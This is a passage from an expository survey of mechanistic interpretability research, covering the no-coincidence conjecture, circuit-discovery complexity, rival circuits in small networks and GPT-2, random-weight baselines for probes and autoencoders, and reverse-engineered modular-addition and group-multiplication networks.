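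To make this precise, the Center uses random reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple logical steps that can be run backwards. Each circuit turns a string of 3n bits into another of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output ending in five zeros. On average, about 32 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is below one in a hundred trillion.

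Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, state the conjecture as follows. There is a fast procedure V that takes a circuit C and a proposed explanation π, and accepts or rejects, such that

- if C has the rare property, V accepts some π
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π

The second condition is lenient because far fewer than 1% of circuits have the property. An explanation only has to identify a feature of the circuit that most circuits lack, not prove that the property holds.

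Dunbar and Aaronson argue that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. Good performance by a neural network is roughly this kind of rare behaviour, since a network with random weights would almost never add thousands of unfamiliar pairs of numbers correctly. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

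The conjecture is weaker than the existence claim in one respect. It allows an explanation π that is longer than the circuit itself, whereas the existence claim requires a description shorter than the list of weights. This is because "fast" means that the time V needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and π can be as long as that time allows. The conjecture also does not require π to be unique or readable.

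The principle also does not cover every surprising fact. Hilton, a researcher at the Center, points out that someone who checks about a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance, should expect about ten to hold for no reason. Only an excess over that number needs an explanation. The same caution applies to a researcher who tests thousands of features in a network and reports the most striking ones.

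A little evidence supports the conjecture. Neyman, also at the Center, reports that in experiments with small circuits built to have the property, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. But the conjecture also covers circuits that have the property by chance. Refuting it would be difficult, because that would require proving that no fast procedure works, and such proofs are among the hardest in computer science.

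Dunbar and Aaronson still treated the conjecture as open in October 2025. They prepared a version for neural networks, which first requires a type of random network whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise a coincidence may not be surprising. For example, if a network gives almost the same output for every input, it is not surprising that none of a million inputs gives an output whose numbers are all negative.

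They proved that very wide random networks have this independence exactly when the formula that each unit applies to its sum is non-linear and averages zero over normally distributed sums. ReLU, a common formula that replaces negative numbers with 0, doesn't meet this condition because its average is about 0.4. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation rises towards 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting the average from ReLU's output makes it meet the condition.

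*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's turn in 2025 to a related goal, understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The usual way to estimate how often a network gives a certain output is to run it on many random inputs and count. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a method working from the network's structure can always do at least as well. This is easy for the exclusive-or network, since the formulas show that exactly half of the inputs give 1. If the principle holds for large networks, they contain structure that is usable in practice, though perhaps only by a computer. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how many of its technical problems have since come from the principle.

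### How hard circuits are to find

A short explanation of a network may exist but take too long to find. Researchers often look for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. This search is based on the idea that networks may carry out their tasks through small circuits, which *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls the circuit hypothesis. A network with 100 units has 2 to the power of 100 subsets of units, and a computer that checked a billion billion subsets per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

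Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable. On standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case without the running time becoming impractical as networks get larger. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help. They also proved that some more modest searches are feasible. For example, a researcher can remove units one at a time for as long as the behaviour survives on a given set of inputs. This is quick, but the remaining circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. Sun and Toneva, citing the intractability result, do not require circuits to be minimal.

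Intractability results describe the worst case. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is also intractable in general, yet computers have found provably shortest tours of tens of thousands of cities, because real maps are easier than the worst case. Trained networks may be easier too. The training experiments by Sutter and colleagues give some hope of this, since the algorithm became easier to match as the model improved.

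Explanations of other networks may be harder to find. Dunbar and Aaronson note that cryptographic methods can hide a model's workings from anyone who inspects it. Such a model has a short explanation, which its maker knows, but no one else could find it in any reasonable time. The existence claim is therefore true of this network but of little use to anyone except its maker.

An ordinary trained network is neither a random circuit nor one deliberately designed to hide how it works. A proof that it has a short explanation would have to start from the data and the training procedure, or from the finished weights. Researchers have produced proofs from the weights for a few very small networks. For large ones, they can run the same tests on trained and untrained networks and measure what training adds.

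## Experiments that count rival explanations and test untrained networks

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that rival explanations exist when researchers may use any alignment map, but not how many remain under the simpler methods researchers normally use. In a very small network, a computer can check every candidate explanation. In larger networks, researchers can search for rivals, and they can run the same methods on networks with random weights to see which results depend on training.

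### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the criteria together single out one explanation. They trained a small network on exclusive-or. It had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. These are joined by 18 connections, so there are only 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep and which to remove.

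Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies researchers use to explain a network. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what the circuit's units compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that carry it out, using interventions to test the match.

| What they counted | Condition for a perfect score | Number found |
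|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the right output for all four inputs without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every unit acts as a logic gate, and the gates together compute exclusive-or | 45,543 |
| Mappings from an algorithm to the network | Interventions on the algorithm and the network always have matching effects | 159, for two algorithms |

There is more than one interpretation, but the exact number is uncertain. The paper's text gives an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all, but a diagram gives 25, and Méloux and colleagues do not explain the difference.

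A network can have several perfect circuits if it does the same work more than once. Suppose the exclusive-or network from earlier had another unit, h4, with the same formula as h2, and the output unit subtracted both:

output = step(h1 − h2 − h4 − 0.5)

The outputs are the same as before, and they stay the same if a researcher removes either h4 or h2 by setting it to 0. So h1 and h2 form a perfect circuit, h1 and h4 form another, and all three units form a third.

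A single circuit can also have several interpretations, because someone has to decide which activations count as true. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as true, but AND if only 2 does.

Two explanations differ only in detail if one fills in steps that the other leaves out, as the arithmetic trace does for the OR-and-AND explanation. They are incompatible if they attribute the behaviour to different parts or steps. For example, "h1 and h2 alone produce the output" contradicts "h1 and h4 alone produce the output". The contradiction depends on the word "alone", because h1 and h2 are enough to produce the output, and so are h1 and h4. The 85 circuits are therefore evidence against calling any one of them the mechanism, but not against a larger explanation that covers them all.

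Some of the interpretations also differ only in notation, so there must be fewer real rivals than the number of interpretations counted. For example, two of the formulas that Méloux and colleagues list use the same units with true and false swapped. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test based on interventions and include two different algorithms.

### Whether rivals disappear in larger networks

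Exclusive-or is an unusually simple task, and a network with six units between input and output may have more capacity than it needs. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) varied the size, training and tasks of similar small networks to see when equivalent circuits appear. Wider layers led to significantly more of them. With simpler tasks, the networks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits.

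These two effects make it hard to predict how many rival explanations a language model would have. Its layers are very wide, which should produce more, but its tasks are much more complex than exclusive-or, which should produce fewer.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for rival explanations in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and blocks of units that process each word separately. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component to another. A circuit is a subset of the graph's roughly 32,500 edges.

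Their main task was again indirect object identification, the one with Juana, Kristi and the mango. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50%. They required each circuit to work with all other edges set to zero, and they call such a standalone circuit a sheaf.

To find a circuit, a computer adjusts the selection of edges to reduce a total penalty. Chen and colleagues added a term for reusing edges from an earlier circuit:

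penalty = errors on the task + λ₁ × size of the circuit + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap with earlier circuits

The λs set the weight of each term. A circuit is incomplete if the model can still do the task without it.

The search found two circuits, A and B, that were both 100% accurate. A has 1,158 edges and B has 1,289. They share 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of the circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. They also found pairs of accurate circuits for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

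The circuits overlapped little even without the added penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits had just 20 edges in common out of the 6,560 that appeared in at least one. With the penalty, they had 11 in common out of 7,382. Other methods for finding circuits were unstable too. One, which removes edges step by step, found different circuits when it examined the attention heads in a different order. Another found different circuits when the researchers changed the names in the sentences.

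Chen and colleagues explain this with an argument about sums. If each edge adds a little to the score of one name or the other, many different selections of edges will have nearly the same total. For example, 20 edges that each contribute a whole number from 1 to 10 allow 1,048,576 selections but at most 201 totals, so more than 5,000 selections must share the same total. The model also chooses the same name across a range of totals. Under assumptions about how close the model is to linear, they prove that circuits with little overlap can therefore match the same behaviour.

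This argument makes rival explanations both less surprising and less threatening to realism. A selection of edges may add up to the right total without being a separate mechanism, just as several groups of shareholders may each hold a majority without being separate companies.

### What the rival circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in GPT-2 at the same time, but their own measurements complicate this. When they removed A from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. B can do the task when everything else is set to zero, but it does not keep the model accurate when A is removed. Either B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with B. Either way, B's success in isolation shows what its edges can do, which may differ from what they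 do in an ordinary run.

The shared edges seem to be important. The 11 edges that remained after Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits scored over 90% by themselves. Three of these edges, which form a path from the input through the first block of ordinary units and one attention head to the output, scored 86.7%. An overlap of 0.15% thus understates how much the circuits have in common.

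Chen and colleagues deny that these three edges are an essential core. They removed different combinations from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model still works without any one of the three edges, but it fails when any two are removed. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from their search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. They did find accurate circuits after splitting the task into two sentence patterns. In one pattern, the right answer is always the first name, and in the other ("Kristi and Juana found a mango, and Kristi gave it to") it is always the second. A circuit that handles only one pattern might succeed by copying the name in that position, without checking who gave the mango,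 so these circuits are weak evidence that the model has another way to do the full task.

The three edges also show why removing parts one at a time can mislead. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that standard interventions systematically miss such causes. In the exclusive-or network with the extra unit, removing either h2 or h4 alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither does anything. But removing both makes the output wrong for (1,1).

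Sometimes a part becomes active only after another part fails. Chen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Wang and colleagues, who found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 that do little until the heads that normally supply the name are disabled. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a similar response to removing an important head or layer, which they called the hydra effect. When other parts compensate in this way, the effect of removing a part is its contribution minus whatever they make up for.

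Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. They compare it with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so neither experiment alone reveals what the region does.

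The hydra effect complicates the search for a single small circuit, but an explanation can include the regularity that one head supplies the name and another does so if the first fails. Hu and colleagues add that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable during training and across model sizes even when the components change. A unique explanation might therefore exist at the level of the algorithm, although none exists at the level of edges. But the two algorithms in the study by Méloux and colleagues show that uniqueness is not guaranteed at the level of the algorithm either.

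### Tests on networks with random weights

A method may also produce an explanation whether or not training has created anything to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

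The paper runs a similar experiment on BERT after replacing all its weights with random ones. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews, some positive and some negative. Several patterns of activation correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it isn't due to chance. A random network preserves traces of the words, and a probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews.

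The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If B is the number of random networks, the test computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If a trained network beats all 100 random networks, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three standard probing results.

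| What the probe reads | Model | Trained model compared with guessing | Trained model compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Better in every layer | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Much better | The last layers are better |

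The test of places kept the first layer's trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. These vectors already contain a rough map. They scored about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average location. Random layers reduced this score to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved it. Training the later layers therefore added something to the map, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

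In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using both the trained version of each model and several versions with random weights.

They scored the resulting features automatically. A language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature, such as "words about banking". It then sees texts with certain words marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the feature is active on those words. A high score means the description predicts well where the feature is active.

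The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is no pattern, but it often cannot distinguish patterns created by training from patterns already in the text.

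Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features there represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, though, because it was also high in the control with random numbers.

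Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They cite an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. They suggest that text may be a special case, because most words and topics are rare, and a random network largely preserves this pattern.

### What a random baseline can establish

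If a network with random weights scores as high as a trained one, the score is not evidence of anything that training produced. This applies to probes, autoencoders, and the maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match algorithms to untrained language models. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained versions of their small networks. Only 16 functions assign an output of 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, so random weights will always compute one that has a short description, which makes their finding less surprising.

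A trained network may contain the structure in question even if a network with random weights scores just as well. BERT's layers may represent sentiment in a way that affects the model's output, even though a probe can do equally well from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. The comparison measures only what training adds to a particular score, so equal scores may mean that the score is a poor measure.

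The features of a random network are real. If an activation is high whenever the word "bank" appears, that is a fact about the network. In Harding's terms, the activation carries information about the word, but an untrained network has no task to use that information for.

Beating the baseline supports the existence claim but does little to show that an explanation is unique, because two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both score far above anything random weights achieve. A baseline would still be useful for the circuits in GPT-2, because choosing among 32,500 edges to improve accuracy is itself a kind of training. Running the same search on random weights would help show how much of a circuit's success comes from the model and how much from the search.

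### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, but they do not usually consider them all equally good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability researchers should choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The three they consider most important are simplicity, success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary.

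An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can improve it by small changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score for an explanation E,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call E hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. An explanation patched to fit one awkward result fails this test if the patch adds more complexity than accuracy. But the definition asks only for a peak in the score, and a landscape can have many peaks. Two quite different explanations could both be hard to vary.

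Simplicity also doesn't always settle which explanation is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of it: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They acknowledge that these can rank explanations differently. The choice matters for sparse autoencoders, where the usual measure, the number of active dictionary items, can reward splitting one feature into several narrower ones. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that measuring description length instead avoided unwanted splitting.

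Explanatory virtues can also conflict. The counting explanation of the exclusive-or network is simpler than the OR-and-AND explanation in the sense that it uses one variable instead of two, but it predicts the results of fewer interventions. Someone has to decide whether the extra predictions are worth the extra variable.

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the choice between explanations, but gives an example in which simplicity cannot single one out. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Removing a unit means setting it to 0, and there are four possible circuits.

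| Circuit | Correct output for every X? | Correct if someone also sets A or B to 0 or 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | No |
| A alone | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |

If researchers test only the outputs, three circuits are perfect, and two of them, A alone and B alone, are equally small. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so the two circuits must tie on any criterion that treats the units alike, such as brevity or elegance. A researcher can choose between them only by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

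Interventions show which circuit is correct. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The network's output becomes 1, but the circuit with B alone ignores A and wrongly predicts 0. The circuit with A alone fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only the circuit with both units is right every time. A preference for the smallest circuit would have rejected it in favor of one that describes only half of the mechanism. Simplicity is a safe guide only among explanations that have already passed sufficiently demanding tests.

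Two units in a trained network seldom have identical weights, so exact symmetry is probably rare. But small differences in size are not a good reason to prefer one circuit over another. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits even among those that were both accurate and minimal.

### Stricter tests and longer explanations

The results from GPT-2 give some support to requiring more of a circuit. One method that Chen and colleagues tested can search for circuits that get the name right or for circuits that match the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to get the name right and by 34.0% when they had to match all the probabilities. On a task about documenting computer code, the overlap rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. Much of the disagreement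 between circuits therefore came from testing them on a small part of what the model does.

Even so, 34% is far from a single circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about similar experiments on small networks, reports that comparing a circuit with the full network under interventions separates rivals better than looking at outputs, but does not settle which edges belong to the circuit. The necessary interventions are obvious in the example with A and B, but in a large model, one part may back up another only for certain inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal this.

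A realist can instead treat the redundancy as a fact about the network and offer a single complete account that covers all the circuits. This is plainly right about A and B, and it keeps the explanation unique.

The drawback is that such an explanation is long. An average circuit from the 20 searches with the overlap penalty had about 930 edges, or 2.9% of the model's edges. Together the circuits covered 7,382 edges, or about 23%, and the total was still growing as Chen and colleagues added circuits. If a complete explanation of one simple task has to mention a large part of the network, it may be unique but not much shorter than a description of the whole network. A realist then needs a way to summarise the edges, for example by showing that many of them carry out the same step.

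Developers might also be able to build networks with fewer rival explanations. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that training optimizes a network's outputs and leaves its internal workings largely arbitrary. He proposes adding constraints during training, such as requiring outputs to change smoothly with inputs, but considers it an open question which constraints would help most. Methods that encourage sparse connections are one candidate, but they correlated only weakly with uniqueness in the small networks studied in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*.

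## Small networks taken apart completely

GPT-2 does many tasks at once, so it is hard to say where the mechanism for one task ends. Some much smaller networks do a single mathematical task, and researchers have worked out almost everything these networks compute. These networks are the strongest support for the ontic view, because researchers found short descriptions that nobody had built into them and could test those descriptions on every possible input.

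In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, counting starts again from 0 at 113, just as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

### Adding by turning around a circle

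The network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The number a becomes the point on a circle at the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding numbers then means adding angles, and numbers that differ by P land on the same point because their angles differ by k full turns.

With modulus 7 and k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of the number 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7.

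The network has coordinates, not angles, so it relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For a = 3 and b = 5, the first gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°. The last layer then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

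This needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. But with a single frequency, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. The table shows this for 3 + 5 modulo 7.

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 3 | Sum |
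|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

All three frequencies give the right answer a score of 1, but the wrong answers that score closest to it are different for each frequency. The right answer leads by only 0.38 at k = 1, but by 3.5 when the three scores are added together. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

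### Evidence from the weights and from training

The middle layer has 512 units, and the weights after it turn the units' activations into 113 scores. Nanda and colleagues found that ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies w, reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55%. When they measured the activations along the ten matching directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for at least 93% of the variation in each direction.

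They also removed parts of the computation, an intervention called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they deleted the ten directions from the middle layer, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Keeping only the five frequencies in the scores reduced the error by 70%.

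That last result is good evidence for the explanation, but it also shows that the explanation is incomplete. If it described the network exactly, substituting it for the network would change nothing. The explanation ignores remnants that make the network's answers slightly less certain.

More evidence comes from how the network learned. In a pattern called "grokking", networks trained on this task soon get the training pairs right but fail on other pairs for thousands more passes through the data before improving abruptly. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to define two progress measures and calculated them throughout training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its scores. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from its scores.

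For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell, so the network was memorising answers without the circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on the circles, although its performance on unfamiliar pairs barely changed. Then, up to about pass 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and the network began to add unfamiliar pairs correctly. Training penalised large weights, and the circles require smaller weights than memorisation.

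The explanation that researchers derived from the finished network thus described something that was already growing thousands of passes before the network's behaviour changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the explanation exists only in the interpretation. However, researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to track, so they cannot use the measures to predict when the change will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the most complete demonstration of progress measures is still in grokking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) extends the analysis of two-layer networks from the final weights to the whole course of training.

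### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock algorithm and reported that similar networks use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which lets a network vary the weight it gives each input. Others had constant attention, which weights the inputs equally, so their attention layer could add the coordinates of a and b but not multiply them. Both kinds learned the task perfectly.

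In what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2. The network then doubles this angle. The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With modulus 7 and k = 1, it is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums have the same answer. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction gives little information about the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

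Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving each network only one of its circles. The network with constant attention then failed for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The difference did not affect the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Gradually strengthening the attention produced a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock.

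Like the two exclusive-or networks, these networks do the same task in different ways, so each could still have a single correct explanation.

### What the middle layer does

These accounts did not explain how the middle layer computes its output. Units in these networks can only take weighted sums and replace negative results with 0 (the ReLU formula). Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the layer, but not how such units compute the products in the trigonometric identities. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but that test does not show how the layer does this.

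Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks with constant attention. Each middle unit has its own offset angle, φ. Apart from scaling, its activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and it contributes to the score for c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread offsets, their total would be an integral:

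∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral in the way students approximate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle.

The weights of the main network fit this description closely. The offset in a unit's output weights was almost exactly twice the offset in its input weights, and the offsets were roughly evenly spaced. The sum came within 3% to 5% of the integral. Yip and colleagues also used the weights alone to prove upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are loose because nobody knows an efficient way to calculate how much the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out. Unlike the earlier descriptions, though, the proof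 did not require running the layer on every input.

The same study found a problem with the labels. The main network was supposedly a pizza network, but its overall scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit), so anyone judging it by its scores alone would have misclassified it. The clock formula fits better because most units also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal favours the right answer just when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak.

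### Whether they are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock networks do not use the clock algorithm either. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the sums that enter the middle units. In the clock algorithm, the points for all input pairs should lie on a circle by this stage. In both networks the points filled a disc, as happens when a network averages the two inputs.

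They also proved that in any network where each unit's sum has the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′) and training treats the two inputs symmetrically, the points almost certainly form either a disc or the surface of a doughnut, not the clock's circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Zhong and colleagues were wrong that ordinary attention does the multiplication, but the formula Nanda and colleagues gave for the final scores can still be correct.

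McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, unify the networks under a more abstract account based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks do something similar with groups of nearby points on a circle. In the table for 3 + 5, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1; 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2; and 1, 3 and 6 at k = 3, so only 1 is in all three groups.

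McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They compare the shared algorithm to a standard search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. The comparison is fair, but it means that whether the networks share one algorithm depends on the level of description. An account general enough to cover every network cannot be used to predict which of them will do poorly on nearly opposite numbers. The finding about the disc, by contrast, concerns what one particular network computes, and further measurements could show that it is wrong.

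### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining two members of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

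Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combination ab. The network would then score each answer c by

trace of ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it leaves every card where it started, and the trace is at its largest. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circle method is a special case.

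In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance. When they replaced the relevant activations with the entries of the predicted matrices, the network's error fell by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They argued that the units track cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving card 1 to position 5.

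A unit can check whether the combined shuffle moves card 1 to position 5 with one addition. The shuffle applied first contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts card 1. The second contributes the same numbers with their signs reversed, depending on which position it moves to position 5. The sum is 0 exactly when the two positions match. Any other sum means that card 1 does not end up in position 5, and enough such checks leave only one possible shuffle.

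The two accounts are easy to confuse because they predict similar scores. For the main representation in these networks, the trace is the number of cards left in place minus 1. An answer with three of the five cards in the right position scores 2, and the right answer scores 4. A network that counts shared cosets also counts cards in the right position. Stander and colleagues therefore argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well.

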